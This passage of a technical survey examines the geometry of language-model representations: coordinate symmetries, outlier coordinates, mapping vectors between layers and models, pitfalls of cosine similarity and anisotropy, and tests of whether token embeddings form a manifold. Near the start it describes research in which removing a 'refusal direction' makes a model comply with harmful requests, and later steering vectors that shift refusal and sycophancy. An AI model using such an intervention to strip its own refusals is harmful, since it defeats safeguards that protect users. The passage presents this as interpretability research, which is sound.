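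The entries for cosines and lengths hold for differences between vectors, such as steering vectors, because a shift leaves those differences unchanged. But all three sets include shifts, which can change the lengths and angles of the vectors themselves, as they did for the output vectors earlier. For raw residual vectors, the entries therefore hold only if shifts are ruled out, and normalisation generally rules them out.

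"The model represents this concept linearly" can mean that pairs like "king" and "queen" differ by a constant vector, or that a linear probe with a bias term can detect the concept. Both claims survive any affine change of coordinates. But the usual evidence for them consists of cosines, which survive only similarity transformations. Yao and colleagues argue that only the evidence, not the hypothesis, depends on the metric.

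Yao and colleagues take their main example from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues subtract the average residual vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector r makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing the part of each residual vector that lies along r makes it comply with harmful ones. The length of r matters for the addition but not for the removal. According to Yao and colleagues, the addition therefore concerns a displacement and the removal a line, which are different mathematical objects, though both experiments count as evidence for one "refusal direction".

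The removal also depends on which directions count as perpendicular. With h = (1, 2) and r = (1, 1), removing the part of h along r leaves (−0.5, 0.5). If we stretch the first axis tenfold, remove the part along r, and undo the stretch, we get (−0.01, 0.99). Adding r to h gives the same result with or without the stretch. The residual stream of an RMSNorm model doesn't allow this stretch, however, and both experiments give consistent results under every rotation and common scale. The objection therefore narrows what "a single direction" means here but doesn't undermine either experiment.

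### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

Training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who wants to generalise from such a fact has to show that it recurs when the model is trained again.

Single coordinates don't seem to correspond across training runs. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares transformers with the same architecture and training task but different random starting weights. Its experiments cover a toy model with 104,000 parameters and nine training runs of the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The residual streams of two runs were related by a rotation that looked statistically random, so coordinate 17 in one run had no particular connection to coordinate 17 in another. The experiments did not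 include models above 10 billion parameters.

Within a single trained model, the coordinates are not all alike. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) tested this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If every coordinate mixed many unrelated signals, the values would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A few extreme coordinates raise it sharply. In a vector of 100 coordinates, half of them 1 and half −1, replacing a single −1 with 20 raises the kurtosis from 1 to about 63. The researchers found that the real values were far from a bell curve. They compared these values with those of the same vectors after a random rotation, which mixes the coordinates and hides any that stand out.

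Nothing in the architecture explains this, so the cause must lie in training or in how computers do the arithmetic. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors and provisionally attributed it to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. On its first step, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes a step of (1, 1). If we first rotate the gradient to (5, 0), Adam steps to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) when we rotate it back. The two steps point in different directions, so Adam trains a model and its rotated copy differently, whereas plain gradient descent would treat them alike.

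Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, use this dependence on coordinates to speed up training. Their algorithm rotates the gradient, applies a rule that treats each coordinate separately, and rotates the result back. It adapts the rotation to the rule. It trained models with up to 8 billion active parameters about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. They suggest that such rotations help by exploiting the symmetries of the residual stream and of queries and keys.

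Outlier coordinates within a run are compatible with random rotations between runs if a few coordinates take extreme values while most of the information has no preferred alignment with the axes. A handful of coordinates would barely affect statistics over several hundred.

*Bag of Dims*, from Amazon, makes the stronger claim that MLP neurons write along the standard axes. It links up to 20% of its features to single neurons whose output vectors have the same sign as the feature in over 70% of coordinates, while random controls produced no such links. But matching signs are weak evidence that the standard axes are special. Two vectors 54° apart also agree in sign in about 70% of coordinates when the axes are chosen at random, so rotating both vectors would usually preserve the match. The sign matches do show that some neurons point roughly the same way as some features.

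Inside the MLP, single coordinates do have a special status by design, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. We can reorder neurons, and in common designs rescale them, without changing the MLP's output if we adjust the weights to match, but we can't replace them with combinations of several neurons.

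Whether neurons are also meaningful is a separate, actively debated question. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that a network's neurons are the natural units for explaining it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are easy to describe and sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this sparsity in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

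### From one layer to another

Researchers often take a direction from one layer and apply it at another, assuming it means the same thing there. Yao and colleagues warn that vectors with the same number of dimensions need not share coordinates if they come from different places in a model. This warning clearly applies to a query and a key. It applies less within the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the old vector without transforming that vector first. If we rotate the stream at layer 10, we have to rotate it the same way at layer 20, or the sum will be wrong. The layers of an ordinary transformer therefore share coordinates, but later layers could still use a given direction for something else.

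In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning at most of them. As they explain in a companion post, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector to the stream, so its effect at different layers is easy to compare. They interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

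They describe this as writing in an "approximately fixed basis", meaning a set of directions that many layers share, not the standard coordinates. If we rotated the whole stream, every neuron's output vector would rotate with it, and the finding would be the same. Shared directions would be useful because a later layer could detect a concept with one set of weights, regardless of which earlier layer had added it.

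Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni could not recover predictions by applying the output layer to vectors from middle layers, but their test works only if the whole residual vector is in a form suited to the next token. Their result need not contradict this finding, because a neuron's contribution can keep its meaning even when other parts of the vector outweigh it or the model has yet to select a token. The strength of its effect can still vary across layers, since the same output changes the direction of a long vector in a late layer less than that of a short vector in an early one.

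### From one model to another

Two models usually have different coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so comparing their vectors requires a map between the two spaces. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks converge towards a shared representation of reality. Yao and colleagues object that its truth depends on which maps we allow. Allowing any invertible linear map makes agreement on a small sample trivial, because in three dimensions such a map can take any three independent vectors exactly onto any other three independent vectors. Models of different widths could hardly ever agree if we allowed only isometries.

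Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, chose a set of maps between these extremes and tested whether one model could use another's vectors. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the recipient model answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's residual vector at the word "France", mapped it into the recipient's space, and put it in place of the recipient's own vector at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris". The map is

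mapped vector = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

where z is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, R is a rotation (or reflection) and s is a single number. A standard formula gives the best R from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models know. The scale s is the ratio of the overall spreads of the two sets of vectors. If the models have different widths, R fits the smaller space into the larger one or projects the larger onto the smaller.

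Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the median success rate was 41% (range 34% to 46%). When the researchers inserted the recipient model's own vector for "France", the rate was 55%, which means that many failures come from the swap itself rather than the map. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. The researchers tested the map on facts about subjects they had not used to fit it, so the successes can't be explained by fitting the map to those same subjects.

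More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can fit any linear map but penalises large weights, did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. A small neural network had the same results. With fewer than 5,000 examples, these maps may overfit, so their worse results don't prove that the true relation is a rotation.

The choice of scale also matters. Keeping the rotation but choosing s by least squares gave worse results in 13 pairs and better results in none. Least squares gives a smaller s whenever the fit is imperfect, which pulls every mapped vector towards μ_B, the average over all subjects. Because the map adds μ_B after scaling, a smaller s changes the vector's direction as well as its length, and normalisation can't correct the direction. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions in a similar way, and a rescaled version was better than the rotation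 in four pairs and worse in three.

Mapping vectors from one model to a third through a second kept a median of 99% of the direct map's accuracy. A rotation between only 256 main directions of variation in each model kept 74%. Cheng and colleagues also used vectors from a donor model to recover 18% of the facts that a recipient model had stored but failed to recall. All this evidence comes from vectors at the last token of a fact's subject, at layers chosen because transfer worked best there.

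Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token tables without fitting a map between them. They computed the cosines between all pairs of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines across models of the same family. Cosines don't change when a table is rotated, and they can be compared even between models of different widths. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and most Llama 3 models, but low for Gemma 2. In the Llama 3 models with separate embedding and output tables, the output vectors matched those of other models, but the embedding vectors did not. Part of a low correlation could come from the arbitrary common vector that can be added to each model's output table.

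They then used the output tables to transfer steering vectors between models. They fitted a linear map from one model's output vectors to the other's, using 100,000 tokens, and applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers. In most cases, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models changed behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal in the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models about as well as the originals in most cases.

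An output vector acts on the final state through a dot product, as a probe does, whereas a steering vector is a displacement. A map fitted on one kind of vector should therefore generally fail on the other, as in the stretching example. The two kinds transform alike only under a rotation, apart from a common scale, which matters little here because the researchers varied the steering strength. The successful transfer therefore suggests that the spaces of related models differ by something close to a rotation, at least along the directions used for steering, which agrees with *Plato's Key*.

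Keys and values need a different kind of map, because each head's coordinates are largely arbitrary. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) removes the rotary positions from the keys and then fits a separate linear map for each head. Maps from one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted 56% of the variance in the keys of the 32-billion-parameter version and 32% of the variance in its values. Using several source layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%. The figures also depend on the coordinates, since stretching a well-predicted axis would raise them without changing the model. Task accuracy doesn't depend on the coordinates. The larger study covered six pairs of models. In four of them, the receiving model kept 73–98% of its accuracy when it used the mapped keys and values, but in the other two its accuracy fell sharply.

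Vectors can also match closely in direction and still differ in the information a model uses. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang (2026) fitted a linear map from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. The mapped vectors had a cosine of about 0.97 with the real ones, but inserting them did not transfer useful intermediate reasoning steps. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) show how this can happen. Their cosine is 0.98, but if the first coordinate is the same for every input, only the second carries information about the input, and the two vectors have opposite signs in that coordinate.

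## What cosine similarity and nearest neighbours show

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 and can arise in two ways. They may be the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) after a tenfold stretch of the first axis. They may also be the opposite vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) plus a shared offset of (10, 0). You can't distinguish these cases from the cosine alone, and each needs a different correction.

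### Stretching one axis

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies the stretch in matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems. The model gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in an item from their dot product. As with queries and keys, we can multiply every item's first coordinate by 10 and divide every user's by 10 without changing any prediction. But this turns the film vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.98.

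The penalty on large numbers determines whether training settles on one particular stretch. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned tables, all stretches incur the same penalty, so the cosines are arbitrary. In the extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted stretch makes every item perpendicular to every other. If the penalty applies to each table separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Even then, the cosines may not be the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues also expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, because each layer may have its own regularisation and so its own implicit stretch.

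*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the vectors can't be stretched freely, because stretching would change their lengths. Rescaling them to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

The proof in the reply does not account for stretches that lengthen one coordinate and shorten another. Scaled to length 1, the original films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. This is possible only because the two films have the same squared coordinates. In a varied catalogue with at least as many items as dimensions, normally no such stretch keeps every length at 1, so Bouhsine's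 conclusion holds in practice.

This defence covers sentence-embedding models that normalise their vectors during training. It doesn't cover the token vectors inside an ordinary language model, because nothing fixes their lengths and the output layer uses plain dot products. In a model with a separate output table, the coordinates of the output vectors can be rescaled just as those of the film vectors can. The final normalisation has one learned gain per coordinate, so we can divide the first gain by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every output vector by 10 without changing any logit. We can correct for this by multiplying each coordinate of the output vectors by its gain before computing cosines, which gives the same result for every such rescaling.

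Cosine similarity is safer to use on embedding vectors and residual vectors, because normalisation rules out stretching the residual stream along one axis. Their cosines are therefore properties of the model, but training does not require them to match similarity in meaning.

### A shared offset

Subtracting the mean removes a shared offset. The mean of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. This value is uninformative, because any two different vectors point in opposite directions after we subtract their own mean. The mean therefore has to come from a large sample, such as the whole vocabulary.

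For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, counting each vector with itself, equals the squared length of their mean. It therefore measures how far the centre of the cloud of vectors is from zero, not the cloud's shape. A long thin cloud centred on zero, for example, has an average cosine of about zero even though its vectors are spread very unevenly over directions. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) makes this objection to much of the research on such unevenness, which is called anisotropy. That research drew heavily on a 2019 study by Ethayarajh, who found average cosines approaching 1 between contextual vectors in BERT and GPT-2 and concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

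Token vectors in older models were also offset from the origin, though by varying amounts. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists average cosines between embedding vectors of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.44 for one version of BERT and 0.02 for the base version of RoBERTa. Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that token vectors spread almost evenly around their own centre, so the apparent cone came mainly from a shift shared by all the vectors, according to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026).

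*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces this shift to the Adam training algorithm. Each training step pushes the correct token's output vector towards the final state h and all the others away from it, in proportion to their probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the first is correct, the pushes are +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h. These add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean unchanged. Adam divides each push by the typical gradient size, which enlarges the pushes on rare tokens because their gradients are usually small. If the third token is rare and its push grows tenfold, the sum becomes −1.8h and the mean moves.

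Their remedy, Coupled Adam, uses one shared estimate of gradient size for all tokens. In a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the mean vector from 82% of the average vector length to 3%. The correlation between the cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. With standard Adam, that correlation had been 0.15 after 5 billion tokens, so the cosines came to match human ratings less well while the model's predictions improved. Average accuracy on downstream tasks was similar with both algorithms (34.6% and 35.0%). Removing the offset may not account for the whole gain, because Coupled Adam also reversed the relation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector.

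In exact arithmetic, an offset shared by all output vectors does not affect the probabilities. In a computer, it can make all the logits large, which increases rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. Rounding the first down to 128 lowers its probability from 14.2% to 9.1%. In models with 16 to 221 million parameters, they subtracted the mean output vector after every training step, which made training much less likely to fail at high learning rates.

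Centring matters much more for some current models than for others. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares six large open models and finds GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. It subtracts the mean before taking cosines in all its later comparisons.

### A few very large coordinates

The few extreme coordinates of residual vectors, described earlier, also affect cosines. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports coordinates ten to a hundred times the median in every transformer it examines. Their size varies by model, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B.

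One such coordinate can determine a cosine almost alone. Suppose two vectors both have 100 in the same coordinate and 1 or −1 at random in the other 999. The large coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product, the others mostly cancel, and each squared length is 10,999, so the cosine is about 0.91. Centring solves the problem if the large coordinate is the same in every vector. If it is 100 in half of them and −100 in the rest, its mean is zero, so centring leaves it unchanged. The cosine of two vectors is then about 0.91 if their large coordinates have the same sign and about −0.91 if they don't.

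In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured how much this matters for comparing sentences. The study applied 19 similarity measures to vectors from 19 models and checked the results against human labels in seven datasets. In ten models, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, the best alternative improved it by 0.055. A single measure gave most of that gain. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, and so ignores how far the largest value exceeds the others.

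The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain with a correlation of 0.95. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the nine models' vectors, cosine similarity's performance recovered and the alternatives lost nearly all their advantage. Removing directions also removes any other information they carry, but doing so changed little in the other ten models. It is also a more principled remedy than using ranks, because rotating the vectors changes the ranks, while the main directions of variation rotate with the vectors.

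Training for cosine doesn't guarantee an even spread. E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model trained this way, was among the nine uneven models, while multilingual BERT, which was not, was among the ten even ones. So Bouhsine's remedy removes the free stretch but may leave a few directions dominant.

Unusually large coordinates distort comparisons of meaning, but the model may still depend on them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that those in the last layer raise the scores of frequent tokens, which are sensible default guesses. It also found that the other coordinates together can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Most of these last-layer coordinates are not unusually large in earlier layers, which suggests that their role is specific to the output.

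### Whether the crowding is inherent or harmful

Adam can't be the only cause of crowding. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found it in character-based models, in transformers trained on data other than text, and even in untrained layers. During training, queries and keys drifted along a shared direction, which allows larger attention scores, so a head can concentrate on a few tokens. This explanation is about vectors inside the network, while the Adam explanation is about token tables, so both can be right.

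However, crowding doesn't appear in every kind of vector. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* and found low average cosines between final-layer vectors, even in models whose output vectors had high average cosines.

The same models show that crowding in the output table is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Kulkarni and colleagues mainly measured crowding by effective rank, which is how evenly a table uses its directions. Better models tended to have a higher effective rank, but there were many exceptions in both directions. Larger training batches raised effective rank without reliably improving predictions. Among the smallest models, weak weight decay lowered it and gave the best results, although these models performed much worse when the researchers stored their weights at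 lower precision.

Earlier researchers attributed a decline late in the training of small Pythia models to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues saw the decline in Pythia-14M but not in a nearly identical OLMo model, even in a version whose effective rank fell much lower. Their models had at most 75 million parameters outside the token tables, so larger models may behave differently.

Rudman and Eickhoff varied how evenly the vectors were spread while fine-tuning three models on nine tasks. Making the spread less even improved performance in most cases. An older remedy, penalising high average cosines, shifted the mean of the vectors but did not change the shape of their distribution. Crowding is therefore a problem mainly for people who interpret raw cosines, and it is much less clear that it harms the model.

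### Frequent words

Cosines also vary with how often a word occurs. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water", and computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for that word. They counted the meanings as the same if the cosine exceeded a threshold of about 0.8. For the most frequent words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, but the cosine exceeded the threshold in only 25%.

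The effect remained when they controlled for the number of senses a word has, its part of speech and whether its form changed. They attribute this to frequent words' vectors spreading more widely across contexts. Across 39,621 words, the radius of the smallest ball enclosing the vectors of ten occurrences of a word had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. On a second dataset, adding frequency to a linear prediction of human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so a simple correction doesn't solve the problem.

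This gap may differ in size in current models, but frequency still affects their vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked embedding tables through training, after the initial warm-up. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5. In EuroBERT, which balances its training data across languages, the relation was weak or absent. These results are compatible with the finding for BERT, which concerns a word's contextual vectors after training rather than a stored vector during training. Comparisons between two groups of words should therefore match the groups by frequency, because otherwise a difference in cosine may have nothing to do with meaning.

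### How large a cosine chance produces

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so roughly 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. Nearly perpendicular vectors for two concepts are therefore not evidence that the model separates those concepts. Even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

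This baseline assumes that the vectors spread evenly over all dimensions. If they are centred but uneven, the standard deviation is roughly one over the square root of the participation ratio, the count of effective dimensions from earlier. With a participation ratio of 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1 even in 4,096 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. The safest baseline is the distribution of cosines between unrelated vectors from the same model. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) notes that unrelated items can look similar if the vectors are not centred, but that centring makes cosines crowd around zero as the dimension grows.

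Guha set each model's limit for incidental similarity at two standard deviations above the mean of the embedding-table cosines described earlier. The table compares some of these limits with two standard deviations of the cosines between random directions.

| Model | Dimensions | Random directions | Guha's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 7,168 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
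| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,880 | 0.037 | 0.230 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.044 | 0.282 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.036 | 0.999 |

A cosine of 0.2 between two tokens is exceptional in Llama 3.1 8B but ordinary in Llama 3.2 1B. No model had a limit between 0.1 and 0.2. Guha did not centre the vectors, so a high limit may largely reflect an offset that the vectors share.

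Guha interprets the low limits as a sign that models use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. But embedding vectors start out random and therefore nearly perpendicular, and Guha notes that training changes this only modestly. Larger models also had lower limits, which Guha suggests could reflect a tradeoff that favours stability over capacity. The random baseline also falls with width, which explains part of this trend.

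Guha's cosine limit for Llama 2 7B, 0.0645, does not support the claim that training packs token vectors far more efficiently than chance. The claim relies on a formula fitted to random vectors, which allows only 277 directions at that limit, although the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. But the formula bounds the largest cosine among all pairs, while Guha's limit marks only the upper end of the range containing most pairs' cosines, and related tokens exceed it. Nearly all pairs of 32,000 random directions in the same 4,096 dimensions would also have cosines below 0.0645.

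### What neighbour lists contain

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a result, even among random vectors. With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for any one typically has a cosine of about 0.07, more than four standard deviations above zero. A neighbour is informative only if its cosine is well above that level, or above the equivalent level for unrelated tokens in the model.

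Many real neighbours pass this test. In Guha's measurements, variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", have the highest cosines. Some tokens are hubs, meaning that each is the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, mostly variants of the same word with different capitalisation or form. Related words such as "cat" and "dog" also have raised cosines, but lower than those between variants of one word. Lee, Weber and colleagues found agreement between the token tables of related models, which suggests that such patterns are not accidents of one training run.

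Neighbour lists are less precise about how words are related. Guha computed king − man + woman from embedding vectors and listed the 40 tokens with the highest cosines to the result, leaving out any that contained "king", "woman" or "women". Both "queen" and "girl" were on the list, but "queen" was not first. A list like this can show that royal or female words are close together in a model's embedding table, but its order is weak evidence about which word the model treats as closest in meaning.

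## Whether the embedding table forms a smooth surface, and what lies between tokens

Neighbour lists show which tokens are close to "cat", but not whether the whole table has a shape. To look for one, we can draw a ball of radius r around a token and watch how the number of tokens inside it grows with r. If the tokens lie evenly along a line, doubling r doubles the count. On a flat sheet the count grows fourfold, and in a solid block eightfold. On a k-dimensional sheet it grows as r to the power k, so

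log(count) = k log r + constant

A plot of the logarithm of the neighbour count against the logarithm of the distance is then a straight line with slope k. For example, if there are 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the slope is log 4/log 2 = 2.

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend sharply enough. The claim that a token table lies on a smooth surface is therefore trivially true unless the surface's bending is limited. Mathematicians express this limit using the reach, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single closest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, and a sheet folded back on itself has a reach of at most half the gap between the layers.

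### A test at every token

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) uses neighbour counts in a statistical test with two null hypotheses. Under the manifold hypothesis, the slope around a token is constant at all radii below the reach.

The fibre bundle hypothesis is looser and allows the surface to have extra dimensions at short range. For example, on a long strip of paper one centimetre wide, the area within distance r of a point in the middle at first grows as r². Once r passes half a centimetre, the area can expand only along the strip's length, so it grows roughly as r, and the slope on a log-log plot falls from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall like this as the radius grows, but it can't rise.

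The slope does rise around a point on a flagpole that stands on a lawn. Small balls around the point contain only pole, which gives a slope of 1, but larger balls reach the grass and the count rises sharply. A tightly folded sheet has the same effect when the ball reaches the next layer, so a rejection can mean high curvature rather than a real break in the surface.

Robinson and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of tokens in four open-weight models and estimated the slopes around each token. They reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly (p below 0.001), and also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis if the change is an increase. Around "#" in GPT-2, the slope stays at about 53, so the test finds no irregularity, though this doesn't prove that the neighbourhood is smooth.

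| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Median slope, smaller radii | Median slope, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The rejected tokens are mostly word beginnings and fragments. In GPT-2, 45 of the 68 can only start a word, such as "laughable" and "nuance". Robinson and colleagues describe nearly all of Pythia's as fragments or short strings with little meaning, though the list also includes "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman". They suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can be nouns or verbs, and "aunder" forms part of "launder", which applies to clothes and to money. But many ordinary tokens also have several meanings, and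 they don't compare those tokens with the rejected ones.

The number of rejections is close to what chance would produce. Even if every neighbourhood in GPT-2 were smooth, 50,257 tests at a threshold of 0.001 would reject smoothness for about 50 tokens. Robinson and colleagues state that the p-values in their summary account for multiple testing, but the values they list for single tokens look uncorrected. In GPT-2, 36 of them lie between 0.0003 and 0.001, and uncorrected tests would produce about 35 in that range by chance. If they are uncorrected, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level leaves two tokens in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one each in Mistral and Pythia. One real exception would rule out a single smooth surface with the assumed reach, but seven don't show that irregular neighbourhoods are common.

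The slopes themselves are separate and stronger evidence against a single surface. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at smaller radii the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have slopes from 20 to 531. Slopes this high are hard to measure, though, because the estimate depends on tiny differences in distance. With a slope of 389, a ball that contains one token would contain all 50,257 after its radius grew by 3%. Llemma's median slope of 4,096 equals its number of coordinates, so at short range there is no sign that its tokens lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

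Robinson and colleagues also infer that prompts with irregular tokens will produce unstable answers, but they didn't test this by running the models. They rely on a theorem that, for almost all possible transformers, the space of token sequences keeps its shape in the output, including any sharp points, if we collect more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens but no more than w. Here w is the context length in tokens, ℓ is the number of coordinates in each token vector, and d is the dimension of a smooth surface that contains the table. The theorem requires at least 97 output tokens for Mistral, where d = 48. For GPT-2, where d = 389, it would require 1,038, which is more than the model's context of 1,024.

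Even where the theorem applies, a transformer can preserve a sharp point without being unstable. A photocopy of a star keeps the star's points, and places close together on the original stay close together on the copy. The transformer computes a continuous function on the whole space, so two vectors that are close enough give similar outputs, whatever pattern the other tokens form around them.

### Two meanings of "manifold"

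Lee, Weber and colleagues also estimated a dimension for each token, but concluded that the embeddings do lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. They took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours, ran a principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vary most, and counted how many directions account for 95% of the variance. GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, gave these values:

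| Token | Local dimension | Some of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| (random vectors) | 605 | ranch, aval, Station |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zip |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

All the values are far below 1,024, but the same method gives 611 for a cloud of random points with no surface in it, because 1,200 points are too few to show 1,024 dimensions equally. A local dimension near 600 is therefore no evidence of a manifold. The differences between tokens are more informative, and Lee, Weber and colleagues rely on these rather than the absolute values. Tokens below the baseline tend to have neighbours related in meaning, while those above it mostly have neighbours that share only letters with them or have no obvious connection.

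The two groups partly use the word "manifold" differently. For Lee, Weber and colleagues, it suggests that the points around a token vary in fewer directions than the space has. Robinson and colleagues require the same dimension everywhere and a limit on bending. By that stricter standard, a dimension that changes from token to token counts against a manifold, so both sets of measurements indicate that the table isn't one uniform sheet. They would conflict only if Lee, Weber and colleagues meant a single smooth surface, which their method can't detect. The two groups also measure different things. For example, a circle has a slope of 1 in the neighbour count, but a principal component analysis needs two directions to describe it.

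One response to the rejections is to assume less. Bernas and colleagues assume only that the vectors in a small enough neighbourhood lie near one or a few low-dimensional manifolds. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025), which studies a game-playing model, instead uses stratified spaces, which join pieces of different dimension like the flagpole and the lawn. Both assumptions are safer because they rule out less. A small enough neighbourhood contains only one token, and the 2025 paper proves that stratified spaces can reproduce a wide range of growth curves.

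### Vectors that match no token

We can't tell from the shape of the embedding table how a model responds to vectors between tokens. A 2023 exploration of GPT-J was an early attempt to find out. GPT-J is an older open model with 50,257 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its embedding vectors have lengths of about 2, and their mean is 1.72 from zero. Over 95% of them lie in a thin shell between 0.9 and 1.1 from that mean.

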